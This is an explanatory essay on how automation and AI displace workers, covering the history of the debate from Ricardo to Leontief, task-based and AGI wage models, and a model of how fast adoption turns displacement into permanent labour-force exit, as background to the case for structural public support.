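# Rapid automation, disappearing occupations and public support for displaced workers

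## The argument and the claims it rests on

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work that follows when machines or software take over tasks that people used to do. People have worried about it for about two centuries. History has so far contradicted the crudest version of the worry, that machines leave less and less for anyone to do. Atkinson and Wu (2017) report in *False Alarmism* that the United States added jobs rapidly through most of the years from 1850 to 2015, even as technology eliminated trades such as bowling pinsetter and lift operator. That record does not rule out a narrower worry, that the new jobs may go to other people and displaced workers may never regain their former position. Supporters of public help conclude that if these workers cannot afford to retrain on their own, the state should help them under permanent rules instead of improvising after each wave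 of closures.

AI has made the question of how to support displaced workers more pressing. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that older machines and software automated tasks with explicit rules, whereas AI learns from examples and can do work that nobody knows how to write down as rules. He added that firms may adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies, which would leave workers less time to adapt.

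An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks and skills, such as telephone operator or translator. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the work ended, not through their own conduct or choice. The official US definition, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost a job because their plant closed or moved, their employer had too little work for them, or their position or shift was eliminated. It doesn't distinguish between losses caused by machines, imports or recessions. From 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job in one of these ways after at least three years in it. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work. Economists call this last outcome labour-force exit, and it often happens through early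 retirement or disability benefit.

Occupation-specific skill is know-how that raises pay in one occupation but has little or no effect on pay in others, such as an operator's speed at a telephone switchboard. Structural support is ongoing public help for displaced workers, provided under set rules, rather than charity or a one-off rescue.

### The premises

The argument for such support has five steps:

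1. Automation removes most or all of the work of an occupation.
2. New work appears, perhaps more than the economy lost, but most of it goes to other people.
3. The displaced workers' occupation-specific skills lose their market value.
4. Learning another occupation costs too much, or takes too long, for most of them to manage alone.
5. The public should therefore provide structural support.

Each step of the argument can be false even if the others are true. Software may take over some of an occupation's tasks but leave enough of the rest to keep people employed, which would make the first step false. The claim about new work is about who gets it, so counting jobs can't settle it. Some direct evidence comes from Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026). In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, they matched Americans' own descriptions of their jobs to lists of newly recognised job titles,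 and found that younger and more educated people held a disproportionate share of the new jobs, even within the same occupation and industry.

In their account, expertise commands a high wage only if production needs it and few people have it. Workers can therefore lose that wage even if their skill is as good as ever. A machine may do the whole task, so production no longer needs the expertise, or a tool may let novices do it, so the expertise is no longer scarce. In the second case, the occupation may survive while experienced workers lose their pay advantage.

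The step about retraining depends on the fees, the months without a wage, and the risk of choosing an occupation that also shrinks. It also depends on the word "alone". Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which far more AI-using firms planned to retrain their staff than reported layoffs or reduced hiring plans. Such retraining helps people whose employer keeps them on but does little for those whose employer has closed.

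Even if all four factual steps hold, the conclusion also depends on a judgement about what a society owes to people who lose by a change that benefits others, and on programmes that work. Someone could accept every step and still reject public retraining because they think the courses fail, or prefer to give displaced workers cash.

### Three outcomes

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different events as one: an occupation disappearing, its former workers leaving the labour force, and demand for human labour falling across the whole economy.

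An occupation can disappear without pushing anyone out of the labour force if it declines slowly enough. Self-service lifts arrived in the 1920s, and Atkinson and Wu note that some 70 years passed before lift operators had practically disappeared. That is longer than a working life, so at this pace existing workers can retire from the job while young people choose other work.

Workers can also leave the labour force while demand for labour in general holds up. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* reports that about 2 million men dropped out over the past 25 years as manufacturing shrank, outside any recession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found 15.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers outside the labour force in January 2026, when the national unemployment rate was, in Barr's judgement, about at its normal long-run level. Some of those people were old enough to retire and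 may have been content to. But the national rate can be healthy while many people leave the labour force, partly because those who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

A general fall in demand for labour would be a much larger event, but it would not necessarily cause mass unemployment. People may accept lower wages rather than go without work, so pay could fall before the number of jobs does.

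### One hundred jobs lost, 110 created

An invented example shows how total employment and pay can rise while most of the displaced workers are no better off. An insurer in one town automates its claims office, and 100 clerks on $40,000 a year lose their jobs. New firms in that town and elsewhere create 110 jobs at $44,000. School leavers take 60 of these, unemployed people in other towns take 35, and former clerks take 15. Another 50 former clerks replace retiring shop and warehouse workers at $28,000.

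| Group | People | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who get a new job | 15 | $40,000 | $44,000 |
| Clerks who replace retiring workers | 50 | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Clerks still looking for work | 20 | $40,000 | none |
| Clerks who have stopped looking | 15 | $40,000 | none |
| School leavers and people elsewhere who get a new job | 95 | none | $44,000 |
| Shop and warehouse workers who retire | 50 | $28,000 | none |

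Employment among these people rises from 150 to 160, and their average wage rises from $36,000 to $39,000. Yet 85 of the 100 clerks are worse off, including 35 who have no wage. Both figures would be the same if 85 clerks had got the new jobs and the other 15 had gone to the shops and warehouses, because employment and average pay depend on which jobs exist and not on who holds them. The 35 people without work would then be newcomers instead of clerks, since a job for a displaced worker can be a job that someone else misses. The numbers in this example are invented, except that the share of clerks back in work, 65 in 100, is close to the Bureau's figure for displaced Americans.

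Something similar has happened in reality, though the cause was imports rather than automation. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American workers and local labour markets from 2000 to 2019, as Chinese competition hit some areas much harder than others. For each standard step up in exposure, an area lost factory jobs equal to about 1.4 percent of its initial working-age population, relative to less exposed areas, but gained other jobs equal to 3.5 percent, so it more than recovered. Former factory workers contributed little to this recovery, as moves into other sectors account for less than 15 percent of the fall in factory employment. Almost all of the recovery came from young adults who had been below working age when the shock began, and from immigrants in their first American job.

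The clerks' story differs from this one in an important respect. Most incumbent workers in the hard-hit areas stayed in the labour force. They remained in those areas as they grew older, on average without fully recovering their earnings. Long-run loss of pay may therefore be more typical than permanent exit, at least after a shock of that kind and speed.

### Ricardo, Keynes and Leontief

In 1821 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, conceded that workers had some reason to fear machines. He added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to withdraw an earlier opinion. He had believed that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something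 else.

The chapter answers this with a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. By the end of that year they have built a machine worth £7,500, and the other half have produced goods worth £7,500. The capital is still £20,000 and the profit still £2,000, so the owner has lost nothing. But after the owner takes the £2,000 profit out of the goods, only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, down from £13,000, and more than half the workforce becomes redundant.

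Ricardo did not think this was what usually happened. He argued that inventions come gradually and mostly direct new savings, without pulling existing capital out of wages. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and they use those savings to hire people again. A country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad and lose the jobs altogether. The sum also concerns a different problem from the clerks'. Ricardo treats labourers as interchangeable, with no trade to lose, so any of them could start new work as soon as somebody had the money to pay for it. The chapter establishes that total demand for labour can fall for a time, even while owners prosper. Ricardo mentions the difficulty of moving from one employment to another only in passing, as an "inconvenience".

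A century later, John Maynard Keynes put the emphasis on speed. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he argued that technological unemployment arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", forecast a standard of living four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. Keynes deliberately set aside the near future and did not specify how long the temporary phase would last. Even a phase of fifteen years, which is short for an economy, would take up the rest of a 50-year-old clerk's career.

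The American economist Wassily Leontief doubted that the phase had to end. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) recounts that a million long-distance telephone calls took several thousand switchboard operators around 1949 and a few dozen thirty years later. Output per operator soared throughout and would become infinite when the last operator left, so high productivity was no sign that the job would survive. Leontief compared the operators with farm horses, whose output per head also rose as tractors replaced them. In a 1983 chapter, reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief argued that it is as unsound to claim that a worker who loses a job must find another, perhaps after retraining, as it is to claim the same of horses. Lower wages can delay the replacement of workers by machines, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of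 horses by tractors, but rations can shrink only so far while tractors keep improving.

The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million horses in 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. All three outcomes arrived together for the horse, which makes the comparison vivid but a poor guide to cases where they do not occur together. A horse had little to sell but muscle, could not learn a second trade, and bought nothing, so cheaper goods created no new demand from horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people are a deeply social species, which sets human labour apart from a horse's. Leontief recognised some of these differences, noting that human beings can reason and vote, and the remedy in both pieces was a shorter working week with income from outside the labour market. His forecast has held up less well than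 his analysis. In 1982 he wrote of a chronic rise in American unemployment from one business cycle to the next, but that drift did not last, and the Conversable Economist (2016), rereading the essay, judged it a mixture of hits and misses.

### Three positions

Optimists hold that total employment recovers after automation and that displaced workers find new jobs. Atkinson and Wu found that technology did not directly create more jobs than it removed in any decade since 1850. Employment recovered because higher output per worker raised wages and lowered prices, so people spent more. That spending created jobs, mostly in occupations that already existed, from cashiers to nurses. If that pattern holds, many displaced workers will not need to train for a newly created occupation, although a former clerk can become a cashier far sooner than a nurse. Slow adoption would help too. Fortune (2026)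 reported that the economist Tyler Cowen expects government, universities, healthcare and nonprofits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the US economy, to adjust to AI very slowly. The optimists' claim about displaced workers is weaker than their claim about total employment, because census counts compare occupations from decade to decade and do not follow the people in them. The counts support a recovery in total employment but leave open whether the same workers shared in it.

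Others accept the recovery but deny that displaced workers share in it. *Places versus People* is their best evidence among the works discussed so far, and it is consistent with the finding that new job titles go disproportionately to the young and the educated. How displaced workers fare depends largely on the speed of change and on how much the new work differs from the old. Chicago Booth recounts that factories could absorb farm workers displaced by tractors because the gap in skills was small, whereas former factory workers had no industry with similar skills to enter. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) uses a model to argue that rapid adoption of AI can itself turn temporary displacement into permanent exit.

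The remaining position is that this time the total may not recover. The standard reply dates from 1891, when the economist David Schloss mocked the "theory of the Lump of Labour", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues agree that the amount is not fixed but find the reply incomplete, because even if people always want more goods and services, machines may supply the extra ones more cheaply than people can. If machines kept taking over tasks and no new ones arose for humans, labour's share of national income could shrink towards zero. They think new work has prevented this so far, and the main question is whether it will continue to do so.

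*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three claims on which those who expect the worst from AI rely: AI will soon be able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and dismiss people, and too few new jobs will appear. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but would bet against full replacement. HR Brew's *Get a move on!* reports that more than 200 economists, technologists and AI researchers signed a 2026 statement, "We Must Act Now", which warns that AI could reshape work far faster than past industrial shifts did. Someone can share that concern and still expect total employment to recover. Barr describes a possible "jobless boom", in which output soars and a large share of the population is unemployable, but takes a painful and relatively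 short disruption as the base case.

These positions correspond only loosely to views on public help. Atkinson and Wu, who want faster technological change, also want the government to do more for people who lose their jobs, whatever the rate of change. The disagreement is sharper over the kind of help. Retraining makes sense only if there are jobs to train for, as there would be under the two positions in which total employment recovers. If it does not recover, the remaining option is roughly Leontief's proposal of shorter hours for everyone and an income that does not depend on wages alone.

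## Economic models of how an occupation shrinks and whether work returns

Optimists and pessimists about automation disagree over how much work returns after machines take over an occupation and who gets it. Economic models alone cannot settle this, but they show what each side has to assume. Most recent models treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines usually take over some of a job's tasks before they take over all of them.

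### The task model

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) combines two kinds of innovation in one model: machines that take over existing tasks, and new versions of tasks at which people have the advantage. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) extends the model to many groups of workers. Its example is a smartphone, which requires tasks such as design, chip-making, assembly, stock control and advertising. In the model, firms assign each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply.

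When machines take over some of a group's tasks, the same number of workers must share fewer tasks, which pushes their wage down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But firms automate to cut costs, so output rises, and with it the demand for every task that people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks for people also raise demand for their work, which is the reinstatement effect. In the simplest version, where workers cannot take tasks from other groups, the three combine as follows:

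**wage change ≈ (output growth − tasks lost + tasks gained) ÷ σ**

Changes are in percent, the number of workers in the group is fixed, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. If clerks lose 10 percent of their tasks, output grows by 2 percent, and σ is 0.5, the clerks' wage falls by about 16 percent. New tasks equal to 8 percent of their old ones would cancel the fall.

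Workers fare worst when the machine that replaces them is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them as fully as a much better machine would but saves so little that output hardly grows. A tool can also harm workers without replacing them. A better drill makes drillers more productive, but it can lower their pay if customers want little more drilling than before.

Workers can compete for other groups' tasks, and the full model includes this. Clerks who lose tasks become cheaper to hire, so firms give them some work that shop assistants used to do, and shop assistants' pay falls too. These "ripple effects" spread the loss, so the clerks bear less of it.

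The 2018 model doesn't distinguish between the people who lose tasks and the people who gain them. In the version with many groups, a new task goes to whichever group has the advantage in it, which need not be the group that lost work. "Reinstatement" therefore means that labour as a whole regains work, which may not help the clerks who lost theirs.

Acemoglu and colleagues measured task losses from automation and gains from new tasks for 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, a 10 percent loss of tasks to automation was associated with a 12 percent fall in a group's wage relative to other groups and an 8.2 percent fall in hours worked per person. A 10 percent gain from new tasks was associated with an 8.5 percent relative rise in wages and a 26 percent rise in hours. Together, automation and new tasks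 account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. New tasks can therefore offset much of the loss from automation if they go to the same group. Because the estimates compare groups with each other, they leave out any productivity gain that all groups shared. They are also of little use for tracking occupations, since a clerk and an accountant of the same age, education and background belong to the same group, and the group can recover even if the clerk does not.

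New work has been plentiful over the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The pace from decade to decade is much less certain. By one measure, titles added in the previous ten years made up 3.8 percent of work in 1990 and 11.4 percent in 2000. A different catalogue of titles gives 8.2 percent and 4.4 percent for the same years, so economists can't say with confidence whether new work sped up or slowed down as computers spread. If the first measure is right, the surge came some two decades after the first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, a long wait for anyone whom computers had displaced early on.

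### When an occupation shrinks

Automation can increase employment in an occupation if it makes the product cheap enough that customers buy much more of it. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent. Employment equals total output divided by output per worker. If output per worker doubles and the price halves, sales rise by a factor of 2^e, and employment changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1). The occupation shrinks if e is below 1 and grows if e is above 1.

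But the price may fall by less than half. If wages make up half the cost of the product, doubling output per worker cuts that cost by a quarter. The table shows employment in each case as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity (e) | Price halves | Price falls by a quarter | Machines do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0 |

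With the smaller price cut, e would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment from falling. That is hard to reach in work like claims handling, because cheaper processing does little to increase the number of accidents.

When machines take over the last task, employment falls to zero at any elasticity, because extra sales no longer require workers. Before then, employment can rise. Suppose e is 1.5, machine time is nearly free, and the price falls in proportion to the human work in each unit. Employment is 1.41 times its starting level when people do half of the original work per unit, and 3.2 times when they do a tenth. It drops to zero when machines take over the remaining tenth. A boom in a partly automated occupation is therefore poor evidence that the occupation is safe.

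Real elasticities also change over time. Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, notes that American textiles, steel and car-making all added jobs over many decades of very rapid productivity growth. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) argues that this happened because demand was highly elastic at first, and that demand later became satiated. Someone who owns one shirt will buy several more when shirts get cheaper, but someone with a full wardrobe may not. Once demand was satiated, further productivity growth cut jobs. Bessen concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into new industries that require different skills.

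### Adjustment by generations

Whether workers can make such a move depends on how far their skills carry over. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the spread in the United States of new manufacturing technology after 1900 with that of information and communications technology after 1980. They used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to measure how employment changed in the occupations that stood to gain most from each technology.

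After 1900, employment in these occupations grew quickly, and older men moved into them almost as readily as younger ones. The response among men under 30 was only 21 percent larger than among those aged 30 to 64. After 1980, relative wages in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but relative employment did not grow until after 2000, and over forty years it grew about half as much as in the manufacturing case. The response of younger men was 124 percent larger, and the older group showed no statistically significant response. The early rise in wages is evidence that employers wanted these workers long before enough of them appeared, because slow adoption of computers would have delayed the wage rise too.

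Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, or how much the skills in the growing occupations differ from those elsewhere. They compared occupations by their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. Factory occupations in 1900 had a mix similar to the rest of the economy, whereas computer-intensive occupations in 1980 did not. The comparison is weakened by the lack of comprehensive task data for 1900, which meant they had to apply modern descriptions to the older jobs. Other explanations fit less well. Moving to a factory job in 1900 often meant leaving the countryside for a city, so mobility was hardly easier then. In German data, older and younger workers in similar occupations made similar use of computers, which suggests that the technology did not simply favour the young.

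In the model built on this evidence, young people choose their skills when they enter the labour market, based on the wages they expect over their careers. Older workers already have their skills and can only choose where to use them. If those skills are of little use in the growing occupation, few older workers move into it and its wage stays high. The high wage attracts more young people, but the occupation can grow only as fast as new generations replace old ones.

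Suppose careers last 40 years, so that one worker in 40 retires each year, and an occupation needs to grow from 10 to 20 percent of all jobs without anyone switching in mid-career. This takes 40 years if 20 percent of entrants choose the occupation, and still more than 13 years if high wages attract 40 percent.

The delay reduces the benefit of the new technology, and much of what remains goes to people who were not yet working when it arrived. In the version of the model that matches the computer transition, older workers do not respond to wages at all. If they responded strongly, with a short-run elasticity of 3, the welfare loss from the slow transition would fall by a third. This suggests that help with changing occupation could be valuable, but it is not an estimate of what any training programme achieves. The study also looks at who enters growing occupations and does not follow people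 out of shrinking ones. Its model treats each generation as one large household, so it leaves out the possibility that some workers lose heavily while others of the same generation gain.

AI could disrupt even the generational route. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior tasks teach workers the skills for better-paid ones, so automating junior tasks may interfere with how people gain experience. A flow of young entrants may then no longer guarantee a supply of skilled workers later.

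### When machines can do every task

All of this assumes that some work remains for people to move to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop that assumption. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, for instance by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines steadily become able to do more complex tasks.

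At first, automation raises wages. Tasks complement each other, so when machines make some of them abundant, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. The gain lasts only while labour is scarce relative to capital, which in this model means machines, buildings and equipment of every kind. If the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

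Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, they climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 percent before machines reach 91 percent of tasks, returning to their level when machines did none.

Investment works in the other direction, since more capital makes labour scarce again. The outcome is a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate under four assumptions about speed:

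| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, followed by a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

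Wages still collapse with the values used in these simulations, even if the supply of hard tasks never runs out, when the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking by more than 18 percent a year. Below that rate, wages grow in the long run. The threshold depends on how productive capital is and how much people save, so it can't be used to tell how fast a real economy could safely automate. The last scenario is the most relevant to displaced workers because wages start growing again only after several years at a very low level.

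In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes AGI and asks where wages end up as computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which people value but growth does not require. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never keep up with the rest of the economy, but people may keep doing some supplementary work.

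From then on, computing power sets the value of human work. If a machine needs a certain amount of computation to do a job, a worker who does it saves that amount, and no employer will pay more than the saving is worth. Output becomes a sum:

**output = A × (computing power + computing power that human work saves)**

A is the output from one unit of computing power, and the equation covers the case in which all work is bottleneck work. Human work adds to total output but no longer multiplies it. Since computing power grows and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages stay positive, though they may be small. If the computation to replace a translator for a year costs $3,000, the translator earns at most $3,000. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because charging more would make it worth automating.

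Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall from a peak reached through capital and partial automation, but still end no lower than in an economy without machines. However, workers in the separate zone would need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

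The guarantee covers only the total, so individual occupations can still lose badly. When machines take over the last task that a group's skills fit, the group has no other work to move to, and its wage drops to the cost of the computing that replaces it. Workers with the most valuable skills can lose the most. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power is limiting automation. But if the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate a task, they can fall suddenly when somebody works it out.

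Several assumptions drive these results, and economists can reasonably dispute each of them:

- **New tasks.** Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs contain anything new. Writing prompts for an AI system was a new occupation, but it consisted of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging, which people had always done. If machines can already do the components, the reinstatement effect disappears.
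- **Hard tasks.** If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and enough difficult ones always remain, wages can rise forever. If the abilities of the brain set a limit, machines eventually reach it.
- **Human preference.** Restrepo argues that enough computation could make up for a missing human touch, for instance with a tireless AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that society reserves for people. Enough of these could keep wages growing, because a ban on automation also removes the ceiling that automation puts on pay.
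- **Scarce resources.** When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, which receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research has the opposite effect and can lift wages again after a collapse.

Slowing automation could also protect wages but reduce output. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, when a government holds automation back to maximise wage growth, the economy loses little output at first but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced.

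### What models can establish

These models show that higher productivity need not eventually raise everyone's pay, and that people could still earn wages even if machines could do everything. What actually happens depends on facts the models cannot supply, such as how quickly new tasks will appear and whether machines will remain unable to do some human tasks. Economists choose values for these unknowns, and their choices largely determine the results.

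They are also weak on permanent exclusion from work. In both models of full automation, wages fall until employers want to hire everyone, so nobody is ever unemployed. In practice, wages cannot always fall that far. The law may set a minimum, and people may prefer a pension, disability benefit or their family's support to a job at $3,000 a year. A collapse in pay in these models could therefore appear in official statistics as people leaving the labour force. Studying exit directly requires a model in which workers can give up looking for work, such as Levy Yeyati's model of adoption speed.

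## Models of what happens when automation outruns retraining

Levy Yeyati asks whether the same amount of automation does more lasting harm when it arrives faster. In the model, machines eventually take over a fixed share of work, and only the pace varies. Pace matters because an economy has limited adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers it can move into new jobs in a year. It takes time to add instructors, training places and career advice, so people can lose jobs faster than they can find new ones.

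### From adoption to layoffs

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

**yearly growth in adoption = speed × share adopted × share not yet adopted**

Levy Yeyati assumes that machines eventually do 35 percent of all work and have already reached a tenth of that extent at the start. The number of workers displaced each year is 0.35 times the growth in adoption. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, where the two shares are each one half and their product is a quarter:

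**peak displacement = 0.35 × speed ÷ 4**

At a speed of 0.30, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent. At a speed of 1, displacement peaks at 8.75 percent a year, and adoption covers the same range in 4.4 years. Both paths displace 31.5 percent of the workforce in total.

In a US labour force of roughly 170 million, the peaks would be about 4.5 million people a year on the slow path and 15 million on the faster one. Even the slow path would be a severe shock, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers over three years.

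### The queue for new work

Displaced workers join a queue of people who are retraining or looking for work. The number who complete a move each year depends on the length of the queue, U, and on adjustment capacity, Z:

**completed moves per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U ÷ Z))**

The figure 1.26 is the completion rate when there is no congestion, and it implies an average wait of about nine and a half months. With a short queue, completed moves rise almost in line with the number of people waiting. With a long one, they level off at Z, and each extra person only makes the others wait longer. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slow path. The formula then gives these waits for people who do not give up:

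| Queue (% of workforce) | Completed moves a year (% of workforce) | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 years |
| 15 | 2.6 | 5.7 years |

The queue grows when layoffs outnumber the people leaving it:

**change in the queue = newly displaced − completed moves − people who give up**

On the fast path, 28 percent of the workforce loses its jobs within 4.4 years. At most 11.5 percent of the workforce can complete a move in that time, so at least 16.5 percent must still be waiting or have given up. On the slow path, the same share loses its jobs over 14.6 years, and up to 38 percent could complete a move in that time.

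Rapid change also lowers pay in the occupations that people move into. These occupations start with 65 percent of the workforce, and if another 10 percent moved into them, wages there would fall by about 9 percent.

### The decision to leave the labour force

From time to time, a worker in the queue gets a chance to leave the labour force on a benefit or pension. In the model this happens about once every 3.4 years, or 0.293 times a year. The worker takes the chance if it is worth more than staying:

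**yearly exit rate = 0.293 × probability that leaving is worth more than staying**

A longer queue and lower pay at the end of it both make staying less attractive, so more people leave. Their decisions are very sensitive to the value of staying. With the numbers Levy Yeyati uses, a worker who values staying at 10.8 years of average earnings accepts 3 percent of chances to leave, while one who values it at 9.4 years accepts 92 percent.

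Levy Yeyati fitted this response to research on how longer unemployment benefits affect withdrawal from the labour force, and assumed that a quarter of the withdrawals last. The research covered ten extra weeks of benefit, worth about one month of average earnings in the model. A long queue costs workers far more than that, so the estimate for the fast path extrapolates well beyond the range that has been tested.

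### What acceleration costs

Permanent exit rises from 8.0 percent of displaced workers on the slow path to 26.0 percent on the fast one, or from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent of the whole workforce. Levy Yeyati set the model to produce the 8.0 percent, so only the 26.0 percent is a prediction. With half the adjustment capacity, exit rises from 24.4 to 45.3 percent.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gain sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large the remaining gain must be for the fast path to break even. This gain is a one-off rise in the level of productivity by the time adoption is complete, not a yearly growth rate. In the main scenario, it must be 12.0 percent if only market output counts. Of this, 8.1 points make up for the work lost when people leave the labour force, and 3.8 points for the time people spend in the queue.

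The break-even gain is 7.2 percent for welfare, which also values free time. Levy Yeyati values the time of people who have left at 58 percent of the earnings they forgo, so the loss from exit falls from 8.1 to 3.4 points. Time in the queue still counts as a full loss.

| Adjustment capacity (% of workforce a year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
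| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The break-even gain falls again at the lowest capacities because so many people already leave under slow automation that speeding it up adds fewer departures. A low break-even gain can therefore mean that a labour market copes badly at any speed.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two OECD scenarios for AI, in which productivity rises by about 4.1 or 9.4 percent over ten years. The 9.4 percent gain justifies the fast path on welfare grounds at every capacity in the table, but is below the 12.0 percent threshold for output in the main scenario. The 4.1 percent gain is enough only when capacity is plentiful. The comparison is loose because the OECD scenarios do not assume that AI takes over 35 percent of work.

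Workers in the queue also slow each other down. On the slow path, one extra person displaced at the peak causes a total welfare loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the remaining 1.29 fall on other people who need the same capacity. For a layoff five years later, the loss to others is only 0.46 years. Discounting future losses at 4 percent a year would by itself reduce 1.29 to about 1.06, so most of the fall comes from a shorter queue. Neither employers nor the workers they dismiss bear the loss to others, so employers have no reason to take it into account. Some layoffs at the peak are therefore profitable for the firm even though society would gain from postponing them.

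### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work eventually automated | 35% | Assumption |
| Adjustment capacity | 0.44% to 5.25% of workforce a year | Range of scenarios |
| Link between queue and completed moves | Levels off at capacity | Assumption |
| Completion rate without congestion | 1.26 a year | Records of federally funded US training |
| Permanent exit on the slow path | 8.0% | Proxy from one US survey |
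| Value of time after exit | 58% of forgone earnings | Experiment with job applicants |

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, the central quantity in the model. Levy Yeyati notes that about 37,000 displaced Americans received training under the main federal programme in a recent year, compared with the 4.5 million moves into new jobs that the main scenario allows each year. But that larger figure includes moves that require no retraining. A shortage of instructors does not limit those moves, although a shortage of vacancies might. The case for a fixed ceiling is therefore stronger for retraining than for re-employment in general.

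The exit rate comes from 1,425 displaced Americans aged 20 to 67 in a January 2024 survey. Levy Yeyati counted people as having left if they were outside the labour force and had either received unemployment benefit or worked since losing their job. The calculation excluded people who were still unemployed. One interview can't establish whether someone has left for good. Some of those counted as having left had also found another job before they stopped working, whereas people in the model leave before they find one.

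In the survey, the exit rate rises with age, from 3.95 percent at ages 20 to 34 to 6.41 percent at 35 to 54 and 18.34 percent at 55 to 67. Some people in the oldest group would probably have retired soon anyway. The model averages these rates and gives everyone the same rule for leaving, so it cannot show which workers a rapid transition would push out. Its workers also do not get closer to retirement while they wait in the queue, so it can overstate the earnings lost after a long wait. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) addresses the first of these two problems with a companion model in which older workers give up more readily and complete retraining less often. In that model, rapid adoption and an ageing workforce together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

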